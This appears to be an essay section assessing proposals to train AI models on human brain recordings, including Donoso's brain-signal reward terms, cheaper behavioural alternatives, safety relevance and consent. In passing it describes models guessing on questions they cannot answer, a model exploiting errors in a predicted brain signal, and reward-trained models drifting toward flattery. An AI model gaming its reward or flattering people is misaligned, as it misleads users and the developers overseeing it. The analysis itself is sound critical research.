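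A more direct test of metacognition is whether a model guesses when it can't answer a question correctly. According to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of the factual questions it couldn't answer correctly, and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol on 55%. This looks like the gap Mineault and colleagues describe, but it doesn't show that closing the gap requires brain data. A program can check factual answers, so a developer could try rewarding a model for answering "I don't know" instead of guessing.

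The first premise therefore holds in principle but applies to fewer abilities than it did a year ago. It is most convincing for abilities such as consoling someone or judging a motive, where no program can check the answer. Mineault and colleagues add that large recordings of complex thinking would help to explain human intelligence even if ordinary AI research closes the gap first. This is a good reason for neuroscientists to collect the data, but it doesn't justify training AI on it.

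### What recordings can reveal

Mineault and colleagues describe brain activity $X$ as producing both the text and images $Y$ that developers train models on and other behaviour $Z$ that they seldom use. Training a model only to reproduce $Y$ constrains $X$ indirectly, and the researchers propose three ways to constrain it further. Scientists could fit models of cognition to large behavioural experiments and use the hidden quantities in those models as training data. They could add forms of $Z$ such as eye movements and the words of people thinking aloud. Or they could record brain activity during the same tasks, which comes closest to measuring $X$.

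*A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (Donoso, 2026) makes a similar case. All of a person's voluntary actions $A(t)$ originate in brain activity $B(t)$, so a perfect record of $B(t)$ would contain everything in $A(t)$ and much more. Real instruments give only an approximation, $B^*(t)$, but Donoso hypothesises that it still contains useful information that $A(t)$ lacks, such as a writer's hesitation between two words. The paper is a proposal and reports no experiment. Donoso works for Ouroboros Neurotechnologies, a company in Lausanne, and may have a commercial interest in brain data.

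Although $B(t)$ is richer than $A(t)$, the step from $B(t)$ to $B^*(t)$ is doubtful, because a recording can lose exactly the parts that behaviour also fails to show. A model given only the stimulus can learn only the average response to it. If half of the volunteers doubt a claim and the other half believe it, the average may not match anyone's thinking. Private doubts, changes of strategy and flashes of insight vary between people and between occasions. Repeating the measurement doesn't help with insight, because a person can't discover the same solution twice.

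If each recording were paired with what the person did, a researcher could sort the recordings by whether the person went on to change strategy, and train the model to predict neural activity from both the stimulus and the choice. Mineault and colleagues want paired neural and behavioural data of this kind, and this is one advantage it has over recordings of people who just listen or watch.

It is also difficult to infer a mental process from activity in a brain region. Donoso wants to infer reward from the ventral striatum, a region deep in the brain, but also cites experiments that link this region to effort, novelty and the confirmation of a new rule. Suppose the region responds to 80% of the answers a rater likes and 40% of those that merely surprise the rater. If both kinds of answer are equally common, a response indicates liking only two times in three. Donoso accepts that such inferences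 aren't straightforward, and points to methods for estimating how reliable they are.

Donoso also argues that neuroscientists have found and replicated so many effects in noisy recordings that the recordings must contain many useful signals. But a reliable effect can carry very little information about any single moment. A correlation of 0.1 between brain activity and preference reaches statistical significance with about 400 trials, yet explains only 1% of the variation. Donoso replies that training can use statistics from whole groups, which tolerate more noise than a device that has to work for one user. That is true when the researcher wants to know what people prefer on average, but a survey would usually be enough to find that out.

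The existing data can't settle the matter because the large imaging datasets mostly cover vision and language. Mineault and colleagues checked this by sorting the tasks in 21 of these datasets by how well AI performs them. Neuroscientists do study social reasoning and flexibility, but typically in small, short experiments that test a single hypothesis. The modest results of brain-tuning on speech and text therefore neither support nor refute the second premise for these abilities.

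### Two proposals for training on thoughts

Brain-tuning shows that training can transfer some information from recordings into a model, at least for speech. Donoso's proposals are meant for higher functions, but they also use recordings only during training, so they fit the definition of privileged information.

Reinforcement learning from human brain extends a standard method in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to produce answers that they would rate highly. Donoso adds a term for brain activity. In simplified notation, an answer $y$ to a request $x$ gets the score

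$$S(x,y)=R(x,y)+\alpha V(x,y)-\beta D(x,y).$$

Here $R$ is a prediction of how people would rate the answer, and $V$ is a single number derived from activity in brain regions that respond to reward or value. $D$ is the logarithm of how many times more likely the model is to give this answer now than it was at the start. Subtracting $D$ discourages the model from moving too far from its starting point. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how much the last two terms count. Training adjusts the model to maximize its average score.

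Suppose one answer gets a rating of 0.8 and a brain signal of 0.2, and another gets 0.6 and 0.9. The first answer has the higher rating, but if the brain signal is added to the rating with a weight of $\alpha=0.5$, the totals are 0.90 and 1.05, so training favours the second. The developer then needs a reason to trust the signal over what the person said after thinking about it. If the signal and the rating always agreed, the signal would add little except a way of averaging out noise.

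Donoso also suggests less contentious uses. For example, training could use a signal of confidence to give more weight to ratings that people felt sure of. This would leave the judgement itself to the rater, and it resembles the weighting of training examples that Fong and colleagues tried with photographs.

No laboratory could scan people reading every answer that a model tries out in training. Donoso therefore expects a second network to predict the brain signal from the text. The model would then learn to score well on these predictions, and could find answers that score well only because the predictions are wrong. Predicted ratings have the same weakness, but developers can check those by asking more people, whereas checking a predicted brain signal requires another scan.

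The other proposal, chain of thought from human brain, scores single steps of reasoning instead of whole answers:

$$S(x,h,z)=R(x,h,z)-\gamma E(x,h,z)-\beta D(x,h,z).$$

Now $h$ is the reasoning so far, $z$ is a possible next step, and $R$ predicts how people would rate that step. $D$ again measures how far the model has moved from its starting point. The new term $E$ comes from frontal regions involved in controlling thought, and Donoso treats a high value as evidence that the step is unreliable. The penalty on $E$ should make the model more likely to abandon a doubtful line of reasoning and try another.

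But a step can also cause strain because it is difficult, and penalising difficulty would teach a model to avoid hard steps that are correct. The volunteers' doubts are also informative only if they understand the problem, which limits the method's use for models that already solve problems most people can't follow. Donoso is also concerned that serious reasoning can take days, while a scan covers a much shorter period. The suggested remedy is to record short pieces of reasoning and let the model combine them, but this assumes that a long argument is made of the same kinds of steps as a short one.

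The closest existing evidence is mixed. Xiao and colleagues improved text models with brain scans of people solving short logic problems, but did not rule out that simpler signals, such as response times, could account for the improvement. Donoso also cites a 2026 experiment that used EEG to align a language model's outputs with people's preferences in image generation. Neither study tested whether a model had acquired a general ability such as metacognition.

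Nobody knows how much data such a test would need. Mineault and colleagues suggest about 500 hours of well-labelled recordings as a first milestone, before anyone decides whether to collect far more. They chose this figure because neuroscience datasets of about that size have been widely reused, but that doesn't show that 500 hours is enough to train a model. At the \$935 an hour that Banville and colleagues estimate for standard fMRI, 500 hours would cost about \$470,000, which a large AI company could easily afford. But a negative result would be hard to interpret, because supporters could say the dataset was too small. The researchers would do better to state in advance how much improvement they expect from 500 hours.

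### Cheaper ways to observe thinking

The value of recordings also depends on what other ways there are to learn how people think. In the linear model of Lewis and colleagues, recordings are worth buying only if they replace enough labels to justify their price. *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, by Mineault and colleagues, surveys several cheaper alternatives.

Researchers have asked people to click on the parts of a picture that matter for recognising what it shows, and then trained vision models to respond to the same parts. The models relied less on fine detail, resisted some adversarial attacks better and matched neurons in monkeys' inferior temporal cortex more closely. Training on clicks therefore gave largely the benefits that other groups have sought from brain recordings.

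Training on human similarity judgements has also improved vision models. In a typical task, a volunteer sees three pictures and picks the odd one out. One group trained a teacher model on such choices and used it to produce human-like judgements for the photographs in ImageNet. Vision models fine-tuned on these judgements learned new categories from fewer examples and performed better on unfamiliar kinds of data. As with the denoised mouse recordings, most of the training signal came from a model fitted to the original data, but collecting the volunteers' choices didn't require a scanner.

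For reasoning, the obvious alternative to neural recordings is to have people think aloud. A language model can train directly on the transcripts, without a decoder or a theory of what each brain region does. But people can report only what they notice, and they sometimes misremember or invent their reasons.

| Source | What it adds to ordinary text and labels | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity judgements | Which things people treat as alike | Shows how people group things, not how they reason |
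| Clicks and eye-tracking | Which parts of an image or text people use | Shows where people look, not what they conclude |
| Thinking aloud | The steps that people can put into words | Misses automatic processes |
| Neural recordings | Possibly, processes that people can't report | Noisy, costly and hard to interpret |

Recordings are most likely to help in the cases in the last row. Mineault and colleagues mention a driver's automatic reaction to danger, intuitions about other people, and cases where thought and behaviour differ, such as hidden intentions or insincere agreement. Behavioural data may never reveal these, however much a company collects.

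Researchers have to find out what a recording means before they can use it. To identify a signal of distrust, for instance, they would look for brain activity that occurs when people report distrust or act on it. Because the resulting decoder learns from behaviour, it is hard to show that it detects anything behaviour doesn't reveal. One test is to train the decoder on clear cases, apply it to unclear ones, and check whether it predicts what people do later better than their own reports did. If it does, the recording has added information. This would be a good test to run before training any AI model.

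Donoso also argues that because companies already pay people to rate answers, the relevant cost is the extra cost of putting an EEG cap on a rater, not the full cost of a separate experiment. But EEG mainly picks up activity in the cortex, not in deep regions such as the ventral striatum and the amygdala. fMRI can measure those regions, but the rater would have to work lying still in a scanner. Donoso hopes that networks will learn to predict fMRI from EEG, but they can recover deep activity only to the extent that it affects the signal at the scalp.

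Better instruments could change the comparison. Mineault and colleagues cite a preprint in which researchers used a thin film of electrodes on the surface of an animal's brain to decode what it saw. They reached 45 bits per second, more than the 39 bits per second of speech. At the time, nobody had used the device in people, and healthy volunteers would still need surgery.

Both groups suggest recording people while they play complex games, such as Diplomacy, a board game of alliances and betrayal. A game would hold volunteers' attention for many hours, and researchers could collect moves, eye movements, spoken thoughts and brain activity from the same players. They could then train one model on the moves alone, a second on moves, eye movements and speech, and a third on all of these plus brain activity. If the third model did no better than the second, the fourth premise would fail for that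 game.

### Whether human brains teach the right things

Much of the interest in this idea comes from AI safety, where the hope is that a system that shares more of our thinking will also behave more as we want in unforeseen situations. In *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, Mineault and colleagues call the approach "brain-informed process supervision", because the model learns from the process of deciding as well as the decision. They think it could align AI with people more deeply than present methods can.

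They also concede that nobody has clearly demonstrated a benefit directly relevant to safety. The moral judgement experiment showed no consistent gain, and they suggest that too little data may be the reason. The vision results are relevant in the narrow sense that a network is safer if it is harder to fool, but a robust classifier can also be used for harmful purposes.

AI safety researchers had earlier discussed brain-computer interfaces as a source of information about values. One idea was to train a model to imitate a person's brain signals along with their sentences. Another was to replace a judge's approval or disapproval with a more detailed signal that would distinguish, say, amusement from disgust. The most ambitious was to use recordings to work out what people value, since many sets of values can explain the same behaviour and behaviour alone can't show which is right.

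Someone who eats a second slice of cake may want it wholeheartedly or may be failing to resist it, and an observer can't tell which. Donoso cites evidence that self-control changes activity in a part of the frontal cortex that represents value, so a recording might help to distinguish the two cases. But measuring the strength of each motive can't settle which of them ought to count, so it would still be unclear whether an assistant should offer the cake.

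Most existing recordings contain even less information about values, because they come from people listening to stories or looking at pictures. A listener follows a swindler's speech as closely as an honest person's, so a model that predicts the listener's response has learned something about words and voices, but not whether the listener approves of fraud. High brain alignment is compatible with any goal, so it should not reassure anyone about AI alignment.

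Recordings from regions that represent reward come closer to values but carry a different risk, because people enjoy flattery and often enjoy answers that confirm what they already believe. A model trained to increase the reward signal could become more flattering than one trained on considered ratings. Donoso sees it as an advantage that some of these signals are automatic, which gives them "a degree of objectivity". But an automatic signal may also record a prejudice that the person would correct, after a moment's thought, before giving a rating.

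Someone could also use the signal predictor to manipulate people. A network that estimates how rewarding a text will feel would help a company make its product harder to stop using, or help a propagandist choose the most gripping version of a lie, and a more accurate network would help them more.

Mineault and colleagues note that people wage war, favour their own group and fall for manipulation, and they propose copying only selected properties, such as robust perception and the capacity to cooperate. That is sensible, but the training methods are not very selective. The vision models trained on mouse recordings, for instance, picked up some of the mouse's poor eyesight along with its robustness. A researcher can choose the brain region, the task and the volunteers. But to choose recordings that show good judgement, the researcher must already know which judgements are good, and could then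 train on those judgements directly.

The usual recordings may also come from the wrong part of the brain. An essay in Asterisk describes the theory of Steve Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety. Byrnes divides the brain into a learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, and a steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. The steering subsystem is largely innate and supplies the rewards that shape what the rest of the brain learns. On this view, a scan of the cortex shows the results of learning, but much of what makes people sociable lies in the rewards that guided that learning.

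If Byrnes is right, neuroscience might help AI safety most by explaining how those rewards work, so that engineers could build them into a system, rather than by providing recordings for a model to imitate. The details of the theory are far from confirmed. The Asterisk essay also acknowledges that the theory has little to offer AI safety if large language models turn out to be enough for general intelligence, since it concerns systems that learn continuously, as brains do.

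Small numbers of participants matter more here than in the speech experiments. Donoso points out that researchers have improved models with recordings from only six or eight people. That may be enough for the sounds of English, which all English speakers process in similar ways, but six people can't represent humanity's views on euthanasia. Donoso replies that companies already rely on fairly small groups of raters. But recruiting another thousand raters in other countries is much easier than scanning a thousand people there. Donoso hopes that shared brain mechanisms will offset cultural bias, but also expects the cost of scanning to concentrate data collection in rich regions.

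### Consent and privacy

When recordings are used as privileged information, the people who later use the model don't have to be recorded, which is a clear advantage for privacy. The volunteers who provide the recordings still face a privacy risk. According to Mass General Brigham's *Protecting Brain Data Amid Rise in Neurotechnologies*, neural data is often more sensitive than other health information and harder to anonymize. Removing a name from the file may not be enough to hide someone's identity, because patterns of brain activity differ from person to person.

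Consent is difficult because nobody can tell volunteers everything that their recordings contain. Donoso counts among the strengths of brain data that researchers could use future discoveries to extract new signals from old recordings. But a scan made to study reasoning might then reveal a volunteer's illness or political sympathies. People also have much less control over what a scanner records than over what they write for a training set. Donoso therefore calls for stronger consent procedures and for measures to protect freedom of thought.

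The cheapest plan for collecting the data, fitting a company's raters with EEG caps, raises the hardest questions about consent. The company would also get a record of the raters' attention, stress and fatigue at work, and a rater who needs the job may not feel free to refuse. Donoso also suggests that people who wear neural interfaces could supply data while they talk to an AI model. That would remove the privacy advantage of privileged information by extending the recording from a few volunteers to the model's users.
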